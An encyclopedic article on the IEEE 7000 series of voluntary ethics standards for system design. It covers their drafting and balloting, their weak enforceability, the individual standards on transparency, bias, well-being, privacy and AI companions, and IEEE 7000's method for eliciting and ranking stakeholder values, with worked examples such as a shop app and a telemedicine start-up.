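# The IEEE 7000 series: ethics standards for system design and whether anything enforces them

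## What the IEEE 7000 series is and how a voluntary standard is made

The IEEE 7000 series is a family of voluntary technical standards on ethical concerns in the design of technology. Its central document, IEEE 7000-2021 (IEEE 7000), sets out a process for organizations to identify the human values that a planned product or service affects, rank them, and turn them into requirements that engineers can build to and trace afterwards. The other standards in the series mostly address one concern each, such as transparency or data privacy. Volunteers wrote IEEE 7000 between 2016 and 2021. In 2022 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted the same text as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022.

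The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes the 7000 series. IEEE is a professional association and public charity with over 533,000 members in more than 190 countries, most of them engineers and scientists in electrical and computing fields. Its standards are produced by the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA). IEEE counts more than a thousand active standards, and the best known is IEEE 802.11, the basis of Wi-Fi. IEEE is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company or order a product off the market.

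### Standards, laws and principles

IEEE Standards University's educational magazine issue *Ethically Aligned Standards* (2017) defines technical standards as formal documents that establish uniform criteria, methods, processes and practices through an accredited consensus process. Some standards specify a signal or a dimension so that devices from different makers work together. Others specify a way of testing something or, like IEEE 7000, a way of organizing work.

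A standard comes from a committee of people who chose to join. By itself it binds nobody, whereas a law enacted by a legislature binds everyone under its jurisdiction, including those who opposed it. Legislators can refer to a standard in a statute, and a buyer can write one into a contract, but the consequences of ignoring it then come from the statute or the contract.

A statement of principles is looser still. The 2019 edition of the IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design*, to which IEEE usually traces the 7000 series, contains eight general principles for autonomous and intelligent systems. One is that the basis of a particular decision by such a system "should always be discoverable". An engineer can agree with this and still not know what to do, in what order, or what record to keep. Two engineers can also disagree about whether a product meets the principle, and its wording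 doesn't give them a way to settle the matter. A process standard leaves less room for such disagreement because it names activities, the people responsible for them and the documents that should result. An outsider can check whether a team carried out a step and recorded the outcome, but this only checks the procedure, and a team could follow every step and still make a poor decision.

Within IEEE the word "standard" also has a narrower meaning. Under the operations manual of the IEEE SA standards board, a standard contains mandatory requirements and normally uses the verb "shall". A recommended practice presents the procedures that IEEE prefers and uses "should", while a guide suggests alternative approaches without a clear recommendation. The 7000 series includes both standards and recommended practices. IEEE SA's web page *PARs Under Development*, which also covers finished documents,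 lists a standard on emulated empathy in autonomous systems (IEEE 7014-2024) and a recommended practice on the same concern in general-purpose AI systems that act as partners to their users (IEEE 7014.1-2026).

The requirements of a standard are mandatory only for someone who wants to claim to have followed it, and nobody has to make that claim. IEEE 7000 is a standard in the narrow sense, so it contains requirements worded with "shall", but an organization that doesn't use it is not in breach of anything.

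### From a set of principles to a standards project

The series grew out of the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, a programme of IEEE SA. In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, slides for IEEE SA, Adam Newman (2017) dated the first discussions to late 2015 and the public launch to April 2016. The founders wanted to get beyond both fear and uncritical admiration of these technologies. According to the Initiative's background note, its two outputs were *Ethically Aligned Design* and proposals for standards.

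More than a hundred people worked on the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which was released for public comment in December 2016 and drew over two hundred pages of responses. A second version followed a year later, by which time there were more than 250 contributors. The first full edition appeared in 2019, and the governing board of IEEE SA endorsed it and offered it to businesses, governments and the public "for consideration and guidance". Alan Winfield, who worked on robot ethics and co-chaired the committee on general principles, gave one reason he joined in a blog post also titled *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). Most earlier ethics initiatives had been national, whereas IEEE had international reach and its standards arm had already produced the Wi-Fi standards.

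The Global Initiative could recommend a standard, but only IEEE SA can create one. Its first recommendation became project P7000, where the P marks a standard that IEEE has not yet approved. By 2019 there were fourteen such projects, P7000 to P7013. Konstantinos Karachalios, the managing director of IEEE SA, wrote in the magazine of IEEE Standards University that he had been told P7000 was IEEE's first standard to deal directly with putting applied ethical methods into technology.

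In the same article Karachalios described the series as based on *Ethically Aligned Design*, but the IEEE 7000 project was authorized on 30 June 2016 (IEEE, 2021), almost six months before the first version of that document came out. According to the 2019 edition, one of the initiative's committees, on methods for ethical research and design, inspired the project. The working group actually started from a textbook, *Ethical IT Innovation*, by Sarah Spiekermann, who holds a chair at the Vienna University of Economics and Business and became the group's vice chair. This origin matters for the content because the group decided early on that users of the standard should explore the values at stake in each system for themselves rather than start from a ready-made list of principles.

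### Five years of drafting

The IEEE SA manual sets out detailed rules for making a standard. A standards committee (for IEEE 7000, one belonging to the IEEE Computer Society) asks the standards board to authorize a project. A working group then drafts the text in meetings open to anyone, and participants must disclose their employers and other affiliations. When the draft is ready, a separate balloting group votes on it. Interested people can join that group by paying the fee for voting rights. Members sort themselves into categories such as producer, user or general interest, and no category may make up more than a third of the group.

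At least 75% of the balloting group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those voting for or against must approve. A vote against counts towards the approval rate only if the voter explains it in comments. A comment resolution group drawn from the working group must consider every comment and give reasons when it does not accept one as written. Substantive changes and unresolved objections go back to the voters for another round. Members of the public cannot vote, but they can send comments for 60 days from the start of the first ballot. The standards board then decides whether to approve the draft.

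P7000 took two weeks less than five years to complete this process. John C. Havens, the executive director of the Global Initiative, chaired the working group at first, and Ali Hessami chaired it by the end. In the first months, the members answered two surveys about what they wanted from the standard. They decided against focusing it mainly on AI or algorithms because they thought that would narrow its mission. Many stressed that engineers get too little time and freedom to work on anything beyond a system's functions. They also described a "two-domain problem," in which managers plan a product in one process, engineers build it in another, and no single plan includes both the functional and the ethical requirements.

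Spiekermann wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017. Its processes initially drew on ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, an existing standard on the life cycle of systems, because engineers already worked with it. Four subgroups then worked on the order of the steps, the control of data in products that depend on other organizations' systems, the use of risk assessment to turn values into requirements, and the ethical theory. Members argued, often heatedly, over what the word "design" means, whether an ethical system may tolerate any faults at all, and how a global standard can invoke human rights that not every country accepts to the same degree. In 2018 a draft was ready for researchers to try out in case studies. Two years of revision followed, with three ballots and more than a thousand comments, all answered. The standards board approved the seventh draft on 16 June 2021, and IEEE published it on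 15 September.

In all, 154 people contributed to the standard at some point. The front matter of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the joint edition of the standard, lists 43 members of the working group at the time of completion and 77 members of the balloting group. The working group consisted of self-selected volunteers whom IEEE did not pay. They came from Europe, the Middle East, the United States, Australia and Latin America, and included philosophers and theologians as well as engineers and consultants.

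The draft won 93% approval in the ballot. Of the 77 balloters, 18, nearly a quarter, are also listed as working group members, so they could vote on their own text. IEEE's rules allow this, and approval would have cleared 75% without them.

The vote shows that a large majority of interested people found the text acceptable, but it is not evidence that a team following it will build a better system. IEEE administers the procedure and sets rules to keep it fair, but it states in its own notice that it does not "independently evaluate, test, or verify" the information in its standards or the soundness of their judgments.

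Adoption by ISO and IEC went much faster. An agreement between ISO and IEEE lets a finished IEEE standard go through a "fast-track procedure", so the international committee doesn't have to draft its own text. The joint edition came out in November 2022 and is the IEEE document with a new cover and foreword. Adoption gave IEEE 7000 a second designation and the backing of the bodies that organize standardization worldwide, but it added no obligation because ISO and IEC standards are also voluntary.

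### What the standard covers, and what IEEE disclaims

IEEE recommends the standard to organizations engaged in concept exploration, requirements definition or development for new or revised products and services. These stages come early in a system's life, before anyone uses it. The standard applies to all kinds of products and services, including AI systems, and organizations of any size, commercial or not, can use it with any development method.

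This breadth limits the standard's detail. According to its scope statement, IEEE 7000 gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy. A team building a credit-scoring model could use it to find out that applicants care about fairness and record that as a requirement. The team would have to learn elsewhere which statistical measure of fairness to use and how to train a model that meets it.

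The introduction to the standard also lists organizational policies that make it easier to apply, including a readiness to involve a wide group of stakeholders, dedication to ethical values from the top of the organization, and a commitment of enough time and resources. Companies that care little about ethics are the least likely to have any of these policies, though their products would presumably gain the most from applying the standard.

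IEEE states in the notices at the front of the document that use of its standards is "wholly voluntary" and that compliance with one "does not constitute compliance to any applicable regulatory requirements". Users have to check the law themselves and rely on their own judgment. IEEE offers no warranty and accepts no liability for the results of using a standard.

The same notices appear in every IEEE standard, not just those on ethics. The Wi-Fi standard is just as voluntary, but a manufacturer who ignores it ends up with a device that cannot connect to anyone else's, which customers notice at once. Manufacturers don't face the same pressure to follow IEEE 7000, because a device can work without it.

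IEEE 7000 is now free to access, but organizations still have to pay for the staff time that its process takes. When the standard came out, readers could buy it or look at a read-only version. In January 2023 IEEE (2023) announced free access to selected standards on AI ethics and governance through its GET Program, which now includes IEEE 7000. In the announcement, the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD and the consultancy Ernst & Young supported the programme and presented the standards as a help to organizations that need to demonstrate compliance.

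The text of IEEE 7000 has not changed since 2021. IEEE reviews each of its standards at least every ten years, so this one is due for review by 2031. Any revision has to begin with a newly authorized project. In August 2026, IEEE listed the standard as active and showed no current projects for its working group, so no revision was under way.

The people behind IEEE 7000 had high hopes for it. In the release that launched the standard (IEEE, 2021), Spiekermann reported that test users had identified ten issues per person and said that the method could reduce project risks and bring "exponential innovation". Evidence that users identify issues does not show that the process changes designs, which has to be tested separately. Havens (2017) wanted certification so that an organization could prove it had analysed its stakeholders' values and built accordingly. Organizations would need a reason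 to seek the certificate, so a second question is whether anything makes them use a standard they are free to ignore.

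## How the series is arranged: one general process and standards for single concerns

IEEE 7000 leaves each organization to identify the values its product affects. Most of the other documents in the series set out what to do about a concern that IEEE's volunteers had already picked, such as bias or privacy. For instance, once a team building a credit-scoring model knows that applicants care about fairness, it can use IEEE 7003, on algorithmic bias, to help test the model.

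An IEEE press release (2025) described the series as addressing ethical and societal considerations "in AI and autonomous systems". That description fits most of the single-concern documents, but it fits IEEE 7000 less well because that standard applies to products of every kind. The documents on personal data also apply whether or not AI is involved.

The year in a standard's number is normally the year it was approved, so publication can fall in the following year. For example, the AI Standards Hub's online catalogue entry, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, dates the release of IEEE 7001-2021 to March 2022.

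| Document | Published | Subject | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000-2021 | 15 September 2021 | Ethical concerns in system design generally | Process |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | 4 March 2022 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Measurable levels |
| IEEE 7002-2022 | 19 April 2022 | Data privacy | Process |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | 24 January 2025 | Algorithmic bias | Process |
| IEEE 7005-2021 | 19 November 2021 | Employers' use of employee data | Process with conformance criteria |
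| IEEE 7010-2020 | 1 May 2020 | Human well-being | Impact assessment |
| IEEE 7012-2025 | 20 January 2026 | Machine-readable privacy terms | Procedure for making agreements |
| IEEE 7014-2024 | 28 June 2024 | Emulated empathy | Model of ethical considerations and practices |
| IEEE 7014.1-2026 | June 2026 | AI companions and assistants | Recommendations |

The series also includes a standard for vocabulary, IEEE 7007, and one for fail-safe design, IEEE 7009. Both began as early projects listed in *IEEE 7010* (Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, 2020). IEEE 7007 covers ontologies for ethics. An ontology here is a formal set of terms and the relations between them, which lets people and software use the terms consistently. Fail-safe design concerns what a system does when part of it stops working.

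### Personal data

IEEE 7002 is for organizations whose products or processes involve personal information. According to IEEE (2022), it contains procedures, diagrams and checklists that they can use to assess their own practices. Its main tool is the privacy impact assessment, which they use first to find where a system needs privacy controls and later to confirm that those controls are in place.

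IEEE 7005 covers employee data from collection to destruction. One of its stated aims is that employees should be able to understand their employer's documents without technical knowledge (IEEE, 2021). Employers can measure themselves against the standard's conformance criteria, but it does not set out how an outsider would certify the result, because its scope excludes certification (AI Standards Hub, *IEEE Standard for Transparent Employer Data Governance*).

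IEEE 7012 reverses the usual arrangement, in which a website presents its terms and visitors click to accept them. Software acting for the individual points to one or more standard agreements, and the website, app or AI agent on the other side accepts one of them. An independent, non-business body keeps the roster of agreements, and IEEE (2026) compares choosing from it to the way artists choose among Creative Commons licences. Both sides sign electronically and keep matching records in case of a dispute.

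IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap* argues for this approach on the grounds that the usual notices give people no assurance and that companies routinely disregard the choices people make in them. IEEE 7012 cannot stop a company from declining every agreement on the roster. But a company that does sign makes a commitment to a particular person, who can use the record of the agreement to hold the company to it.

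### Transparency in numbered levels

Winfield, Booth and colleagues, in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey that found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, but they complain that each set has its own vague definition. They worked on the draft of IEEE 7001, which defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and presented in a form meaningful to the stakeholder.

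Information in a form that is meaningful to an engineer may be useless to a patient, so the draft has separate scales for five groups: end users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. An assessor awards a level if the system demonstrably has the property that level requires. The levels for two of the groups are below, in the abbreviated version that Winfield and colleagues give for robots.

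| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualization or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that explains the robot's last action on request | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
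| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if...?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualize the log |

The levels for investigators build on one another, but a designer can reach level 2 for users without meeting level 1. The drafting group set level 1 at what a well-designed robot of the day already had or could easily add. It deliberately made the higher levels more demanding, and some of them depended on methods that researchers were still developing.

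Winfield and colleagues rate an invented product, a robot teddy bear with a chatbot, cameras for eyes and limbs that let it crawl. The bear reaches level 2 for users. Parents get a manual that describes risks such as a child becoming addicted to the toy or believing that it cares for them, and an interactive guide online. The original design would have scored 0 for accident investigators because it kept no log of events. The bear scores 2 for them with the addition of a data recorder, which an earlier assessment of its ethical risks had recommended.

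The example shows how the levels can lead to a specific change in a product. It also shows how little "compliant" means, since under the draft a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. A robot maker could comply by supplying a suitable manual and offer nothing to the people who would have to investigate a crash. Winfield and colleagues call a bare claim of compliance misleading and want developers to report the level reached for each group.

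Winfield and colleagues refer designers to an ethical risk assessment to decide how much transparency a product ought to have, since the scales don't specify this. In their second example, a company planning a cleaning robot for hospitals decides that investigators need level 3 but not level 4, because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The company has to write down that reasoning, so others can challenge it. A higher level is not always better. An explanation from the teddy bear might reveal private facts about the child, and Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model.

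Some of the numerical thresholds are also less exact than they appear. In *AI Watch*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) reviewed an October 2021 draft for the European Commission and found that requirements relied on words such as "appropriate" and "accessible". Two assessors could interpret those words differently and give the same system different ratings.

### The bias profile

IEEE 7003 took seven years to develop, according to Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*. The summary by IEEE (2025) lists three elements. The standard gives criteria for choosing the data a team uses to check its system for bias. It also gives guidance on stating the limits within which the team has validated the system, so that a lender doesn't apply a model tested on salaried employees to self-employed people. Finally, it suggests ways to keep users from misreading results,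 for example by mistaking a correlation for a cause.

A team using the standard keeps a bias profile, a running record of what it has found about bias in the system and what it has decided to do. The January 2022 draft that Soler Garrido and colleagues reviewed required documentation of the datasets, algorithm, stakeholders, intended uses and the settings in which the system would operate. The stakeholders included people who might influence the bias as well as those it might harm.

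For the credit-scoring model, the entry on datasets would have to deal with proxies, variables that stand in for a protected attribute. Even if a lender deletes ethnicity from its records, a model can often infer it from the applicant's postcode. The team would then choose a measure of bias, justify the choice given the model's purpose, and record the test results. The profile has to state any bias that remains and why the team considers it acceptable. Because applicants and economic conditions change, the team continues this work after launch with data from the model's actual use.

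The draft offered questions to guide the choice of a fairness measure but did not name one correct measure. Soler Garrido and colleagues wanted more help with selecting measures and thresholds and with telling justified bias from unjustified. IEEE worked on the text for almost three more years, so the published version may be more specific. But a standard for every kind of algorithm can hardly set one threshold that suits both a loan and a medical diagnosis. A team that comes from IEEE 7000 looking for a fairness formula will mostly find a more detailed procedure for choosing and defending one.

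### Tracking well-being

IEEE 7010, the first document in the series to appear, covers the effect of AI systems on human well-being. Much of the work it recommends takes place once people are using the product. Schiff and colleagues, who belonged to the working group, describe five activities.

The organization first considers what its system is for, who will use it (including unintended users), and who else it may affect. It then asks users and other stakeholders these questions in interviews or focus groups. For a product used in schools, that would mean talking to students, teachers, parents and administrators.

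Their input guides the second activity, choosing indicators. IEEE 7010 offers sample indicators from established research in twelve domains, including health, work, education, community and satisfaction with life. The organization assembles a "dashboard" of the indicators that fit and records each one's source and domain, why it was chosen and any changes made to it. Changes are often necessary because some indicators describe whole countries, while a product may reach only a few thousand people.

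The third activity is data collection. The organization takes a baseline from users and from a statistically similar population, then measures both again over time. Suppose a company sells tutoring software and chooses a survey measure of anxiety. It would ask students at its pilot schools and at comparable schools the same questions before the launch and in each term afterwards. If anxiety rose only where students used the software, the company would have a reason to re-examine the design. The fourth activity is to analyze the data in this way and make improvements based on the results, and the fifth is to repeat the process with better indicators and data.

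Schiff and colleagues concede that it is hard to attribute a change in well-being to one product. Soler Garrido and colleagues add that many of the indicators are better for tracking broad trends after mass adoption than for assessing the risks of an individual system. IEEE 7010 also lets the company choose its own indicators and decide most of what to do if they get worse. It is only a recommended practice, so even a company that follows it closely keeps a lot of discretion.

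### Emulated empathy and AI companions

IEEE 7014 covers systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states. IEEE says its purposes include protecting users from bias, abuse and exploitation. IEEE 7014.1 extends the standard to general-purpose AI that companies market as a companion, assistant or other kind of partner.

The extension contains 29 recommendations, covering a product from first concept to withdrawal from use. Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* covers topics including emotional dependency, sexual interaction, flattery that keeps users engaged, and "ghostbots" that imitate dead people. The lab has a stake in the document because its own Andrew McStay chaired the working group. It presents the recommendations as a benchmark that regulators and courts can cite.

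IEEE authorized the project in March 2024 and, according to IEEE (2026), approved the result in February 2026, less than two years later. IEEE 7012 took almost eight years from authorization to approval. The newer project was probably faster partly because its parent standard had already settled the general approach to emulated empathy.

### Projects under way and projects that have gone quiet

On 26 March 2026, IEEE authorized P7022, a project on generative and agentic AI in businesses. Agentic systems use software tools to carry out tasks, as well as producing text. The project's main example is enterprise resource planning, the software companies use to run purchasing, accounts and similar functions. IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Evaluation Criteria* is meant to define typical failures, such as unsupported claims, wrong citations and inappropriate use of tools, and measures of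 how often they occur. A company would have to keep evidence of conformance, including versioned test sets and logs that trace an action back to the prompt that led to it. Cases would go to a person when the system's confidence is low.

P7022 is closer to a testable product standard than IEEE 7000 is, because an outsider can check a rate of unsupported claims. However, its scope excludes controls on multi-step autonomous planning and mechanisms for correcting an agent's behaviour. A company could therefore conform by measuring and logging what its agents do, and the design of controls that keep a long task on course would be left to other standards or to the company itself.

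Several other projects would each add a standard on a single concern. P7018, which IEEE authorized in June 2023, covers security risks and privacy leaks in generative models. In mid-2026, IEEE SA's list of projects under the committee on social implications of technology included extended reality (P7030), ethical AI in climate projections (P7021) and human–robot interaction in homes and schools (P7027). P7999, on ethics oversight within organizations, would deal with the people who supervise AI projects.

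Not every early project has led to a standard. P7011, on rating the trustworthiness of news sources, was on the list in 2019 and was still in development in 2026 under an acting chair. In the meantime, the same committee started P7020, on accuracy and source integrity in media, which seems to cover some of the same ground. Four other early projects are not on the committee's list of current projects and published standards: child and student data (P7004), personal data agents (P7006), nudging (P7008) and facial recognition (P7013). The list covers only one committee, so their absence does not prove that IEEE withdrew them.

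### Whether the documents form a system

IEEE 7010 came out sixteen months before IEEE 7000, so it can't have been designed as part of a set that starts with IEEE 7000, even though the shared numbering suggests this. Schiff and colleagues explain that IEEE 7010 doesn't recommend adherence to the other standards in the series because none of them existed yet, and that they hoped a revision might bring them in. The 2020 edition is still current. According to Winfield and colleagues, it mentions the transparency project as relevant, but only refers readers to it.

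IEEE 7001 could have drawn more on IEEE 7000, which could help designers decide how much transparency a product needs, the central question IEEE 7001 leaves open. For the risk assessment that should guide this decision, however, Winfield and colleagues send designers to BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. The scope statements of IEEE 7003, 7005, 7012 and 7014 don't require prior use of IEEE 7000 either.

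The standards also differ in how they define what they cover. IEEE 7001 applies to an "autonomous system", which can make its own decisions in response to data, and Winfield and colleagues call the standard self-contained. IEEE 7010 refers to "autonomous and intelligent systems", and IEEE 7014 to "empathic technology". One product could fall under all three terms, but a team would have to check each definition separately. The strongest link in the series is between IEEE 7014 and its extension.

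Responsibility for the series is also divided among several IEEE groups. IEEE 7000, 7002 and 7003 belong to a software and systems engineering committee of the IEEE Computer Society, while the documents on privacy terms and empathy come from the committee on social implications. Three other societies, for vehicles, transport systems and robotics, sponsored IEEE 7001, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. Some related work is numbered outside the series, including IEEE 3119 on buying AI systems and IEEE's P8000.1, which would score the trustworthiness of AI and so may overlap with P7022.

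This loose arrangement helps small companies, which can adopt only the document they need. But it also lets a company choose the least demanding document, or the lowest level in it, and truthfully advertise that it follows an IEEE ethics standard. A contract that only required a supplier to "comply with the IEEE 7000 series" would demand very little. To demand anything definite, the buyer would have to name the document and, for IEEE 7001, the level for each group of stakeholders.

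## How the process finds and ranks the values a system affects

A team using IEEE 7000 first has to work out which ethical concerns its system raises, whereas a team using IEEE 7003 already knows it is concerned about bias. Clauses 5 to 8 of IEEE 7000 cover, in turn, the concepts, the people on the project, the description of the system and its setting, and the collection and ranking of values. The team then turns the ranked values into requirements and controls.

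### Core values, demonstrators and dispositions

In the standard, the product or service under examination is the "system of interest". *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains the main terms with an app that tracks older customers inside a fashion shop. Students in Vienna analysed the app, and those who went to the shop and talked to customers found that the most important thing it could offer was helpfulness.

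A core value is one that the team identifies as central for the system in its context, which here is helpfulness. A value demonstrator is a concrete way a system may serve or undermine a core value. Quick access to sales staff, easier orientation in the shop and time savings all demonstrate helpfulness. A value disposition is a feature of the system that enables or inhibits a value. In the app, this is a big green help button that uses the customer's location to summon staff.

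Engineers can build a button that lets customers call the shop's staff. The button is a disposition that makes helpfulness possible, but customers won't experience that value if the shop has too few staff to answer the calls.

*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) applies the same terms to a telemedicine start-up whose doctors would see patients by video and refer them to highly rated specialists.

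| System | Core value | Value demonstrators | Value disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop app | Helpfulness | Quick access to staff, orientation, time savings | Help button that uses the customer's location |
| Online service | Security | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Encryption |
| Telemedicine | Equality | Inclusion of poor and uninsured patients; worse care for them, which undermines equality | A screen that hides insurance status from doctors |

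Value-based Engineering (VBE), the design method that Spiekermann and colleagues developed alongside the standard, uses the term "value quality" for a demonstrator. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applies the scheme to the behaviour of a career-counselling chatbot, to identify the values at stake in its conversations and trace each problem to a characteristic of the system.

### Scheler and Value Sensitive Design

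The scheme goes back to Max Scheler, a German philosopher of the early twentieth century. In his theory, material value ethics, values exist independently of anyone's preferences or approval. People become aware of them through feeling, as an attraction to positive values and a repulsion from negative ones. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) argue that a chief executive may consider privacy outdated, but this doesn't stop customers from appreciating it. In Scheler's theory, objects don't have values of their own, but they can bear values if they have the right dispositions.

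An annex to the standard includes Scheler's axioms, under which the existence of a positive value is good and its absence is bad, while the existence of a negative value is bad and its absence is good. A team that took this literally couldn't drop a positive value just because another one ranked higher. Teams can use the three terms without accepting the theory, but it matters for the ranking, where it supports the claim that values don't really conflict.

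The other main source is Value Sensitive Design (VSD), which Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1990s. VSD defines a human value as anything that matters to people in how they live, especially if it has a moral aspect. A team using VSD carries out three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, the team identifies who is affected and works out what the relevant values mean. In the empirical one, it studies how people understand those values and which they put first. In the technical one, it examines how a system's features support or hinder those values. The team can start with any of the three and move back and forth between them.

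IEEE 7000 takes much from VSD, including its attention to people who never use a system but are still affected by it, but VSD has no fixed sequence of steps and no commitment to a particular ethical theory. Winkler's 2023 thesis, *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, compares the two in detail. Spiekermann supervised the thesis and Winkler had belonged to the working group, so its criticisms of the standard come from inside the project.

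Winkler's main complaint about VSD is that it doesn't link values to the properties of a system. Engineers know that encryption serves security, but they have no established equivalent for autonomy or freedom. Scheler's term "disposition" at least gives them a name for what they have to look for. Winkler also doubts that VSD can separate good values from mere wishes. People may want location privacy so that they can cheat or steal, and an engineer can't decide from interviews alone whether to protect it.

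VSD is better in some respects. It looks several generations ahead, and it treats "stakeholder" as a role, so one person can hold several roles. It also remains in use. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) recommends it for bringing communities' values into the design of power plants, but warns that it is hard to select and weight those values fairly and transparently. The ranking step of IEEE 7000 is meant to solve that problem.

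### The organization and the team

The introduction to IEEE 7000 lists five organizational policies, which cover stakeholder involvement, leadership, resources, an open, transparent and inclusive project culture, and a commitment to quality. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) write that organizations must meet these conditions, but ISO/IEC/IEEE label the introduction as not part of the standard, so an organization that has none of the policies has not broken a requirement.

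Clause 6 describes the roles on a project, including a senior product manager, a system expert, a risk lead, a user advocate, a moderator and a transparency manager, who handles what the project shares about its work. It also includes a new profession, the Value Lead, who guides the project in identifying, analyzing and ranking values and helps build them into the design. The Value Lead has to mediate between engineers and managers, and should know moral philosophy, the technical details of values such as privacy, and enough about system development to be useful.

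The whole team is supposed to share the ethical work, so the Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics". A team can also conform to the standard without hiring an ethicist. Winkler still considers the role too powerful, because the same person helps to find the values, interprets them, documents them and negotiates compromises over them. A mistake or bias at the start can therefore pass through every later stage without anyone else noticing. Winkler also asks where companies would find people with all these skills, and calls for a curriculum to train them.

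### Describing the system and its setting

Under clause 7 the team writes a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, in what setting, and how it will work from their point of view. The team should look 10 to 20 years ahead, assume that the system has won a significant share of its market, and consider every region where the organization will sell it. For the shop app, this means imagining a town where most shops track their customers, which raises questions that a trial in one shop would not. Winkler gives the example of a word processor that uses slightly more electricity than it needs. The waste from one copy is trivial, but it adds up when millions of offices run such programs all day.

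The team also studies whether the project is legally, socially and environmentally feasible. Managers can use the results to abandon the project before the team collects any values. If the project goes ahead, the most problematic issues from these studies should guide which scenarios the team shows to stakeholders.

Most products depend on other organizations' systems, so the description has to cover those as well. The telemedicine start-up planned to use an outside video service and to store health data in a remote cloud. If hackers broke into the cloud, patients would stop trusting the start-up, however secure its own software was. The team therefore examines how much control it has over each outside system and tries to get access to it. Winkler sees a danger in doing this so early, because a team that analyses one payment provider in detail may end up committed to it before knowing what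 the system requires.

In VBE the description also records whose data the system processes, who receives it and what the people concerned expect. Recording these details can be enough to reveal ethical problems. The start-up's database would contain doctors' ratings of specialists. The specialists could expect the start-up to keep their ratings confidential and not profit from them, but the start-up may have wanted to use them commercially.

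Some technology is too general for this analysis. Software that recognizes objects in images could end up in a cancer clinic or a military drone. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) recall that Google engineers were unpleasantly surprised when their software was put to military use in Project Maven. They advise developers to start the analysis no later than when someone adapts or trains the system for a known industry.

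### Choosing the stakeholders

Direct stakeholders use or buy the system, and indirect stakeholders feel its effects without using it. The standard suggests many classes of both, including children, old people, people who cannot read, future users, regulators and advocacy groups. It also suggests competitors, hackers and opponents of the organization, who may be the first to see how someone could abuse the product.

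For the telemedicine service, the researchers named 20 stakeholders. Direct stakeholders included elderly people without internet access and students who might want a sick note on the day of an exam. Young doctors were among the indirect stakeholders, because they had not yet built the reputation that would earn them a good rating.

Winkler points out that the standard has long lists of stakeholders but no method for choosing among them and no rule for when a team has enough. More than half of the stakeholder classes are experts of some kind, so a team could consult mostly professionals and hear little from ordinary users. The standard also allows representatives to speak for people who can't take part. A company that wants to keep a product secret may be tempted to go further and rely on personas, invented profiles of typical users. The team would then rely mostly on its own assumptions,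 a risk noted in the standard.

### The elicitation questions

Clause 8 begins with three questions, each drawn from a moral theory. The stakeholders discuss them together with the project team.

1. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences: what benefits and harms would follow if everyone built or used the system as planned?
2. Virtue ethics, which is about good character: how would the system affect the character of the people involved, and so their behaviour towards others?
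3. Duty ethics, which is about principles that a person could want everyone to follow: which personal principles would the system support or undermine?

For the shop app, participants might answer the first question by listing the time customers save and the record of their movements that the shop acquires. The second might lead someone to ask whether staff who wait for calls will stop noticing customers who look lost. In response to the third, a participant might say that nobody should follow another person around without permission.

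The telemedicine start-up's business plan mentioned 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. In answering the three questions, stakeholders identified 253 positive and 214 negative effects on values. They had the most ideas in response to the utilitarian question, but their most original ideas came from the virtue ethics question. For example, they saw that a system in which doctors rate their colleagues could encourage greed and dishonesty among doctors.

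The theories serve as prompts, and nobody has to apply them in full. A team using the first question only has to list a system's benefits and harms, whereas a utilitarian would also add them up and reject a system that does more harm than good. People who have never read any philosophy can therefore use the questions. Winkler notes that researchers have yet to show that the questions capture the theories behind them, and doubts that all vulnerable people could answer them. Winkler also finds it odd that the documentation of the duty question covers the project team's personal principles but not those of other stakeholders.

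All three theories belong to the Western canon, so the standard encourages a fourth question from the philosophical or spiritual tradition of the place where people will use the system. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) treated this question as a requirement of VBE when the standard was still a draft, though they had not used it in the telemedicine case. They also argued that the other three are less Western than they seem, because Confucian ethics has its own ideal of the virtuous person, the *junzi*, and they expected people in every culture to name duties they hold dear.

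### From remarks to clusters

Participants give their answers as loose remarks. One participant in the telemedicine case wondered whether patients would lie to the doctor on video to get a quick sick note, and asked if the service encouraged a lack of accountability. Someone has to notice that this remark is about honesty as well as accountability. Other participants talked about control over health data, its security and staying anonymous. The analyst recognized these as three demonstrators of one core value, patient privacy.

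Sorting the 467 value effects into 14 clusters, each with a core value and its demonstrators, took several days. The researchers chose the core values by counting which names came up most often. They warn that an essential value can rank low if only a few people mention it, so the analyst should also use judgement and then check the result with the stakeholders.

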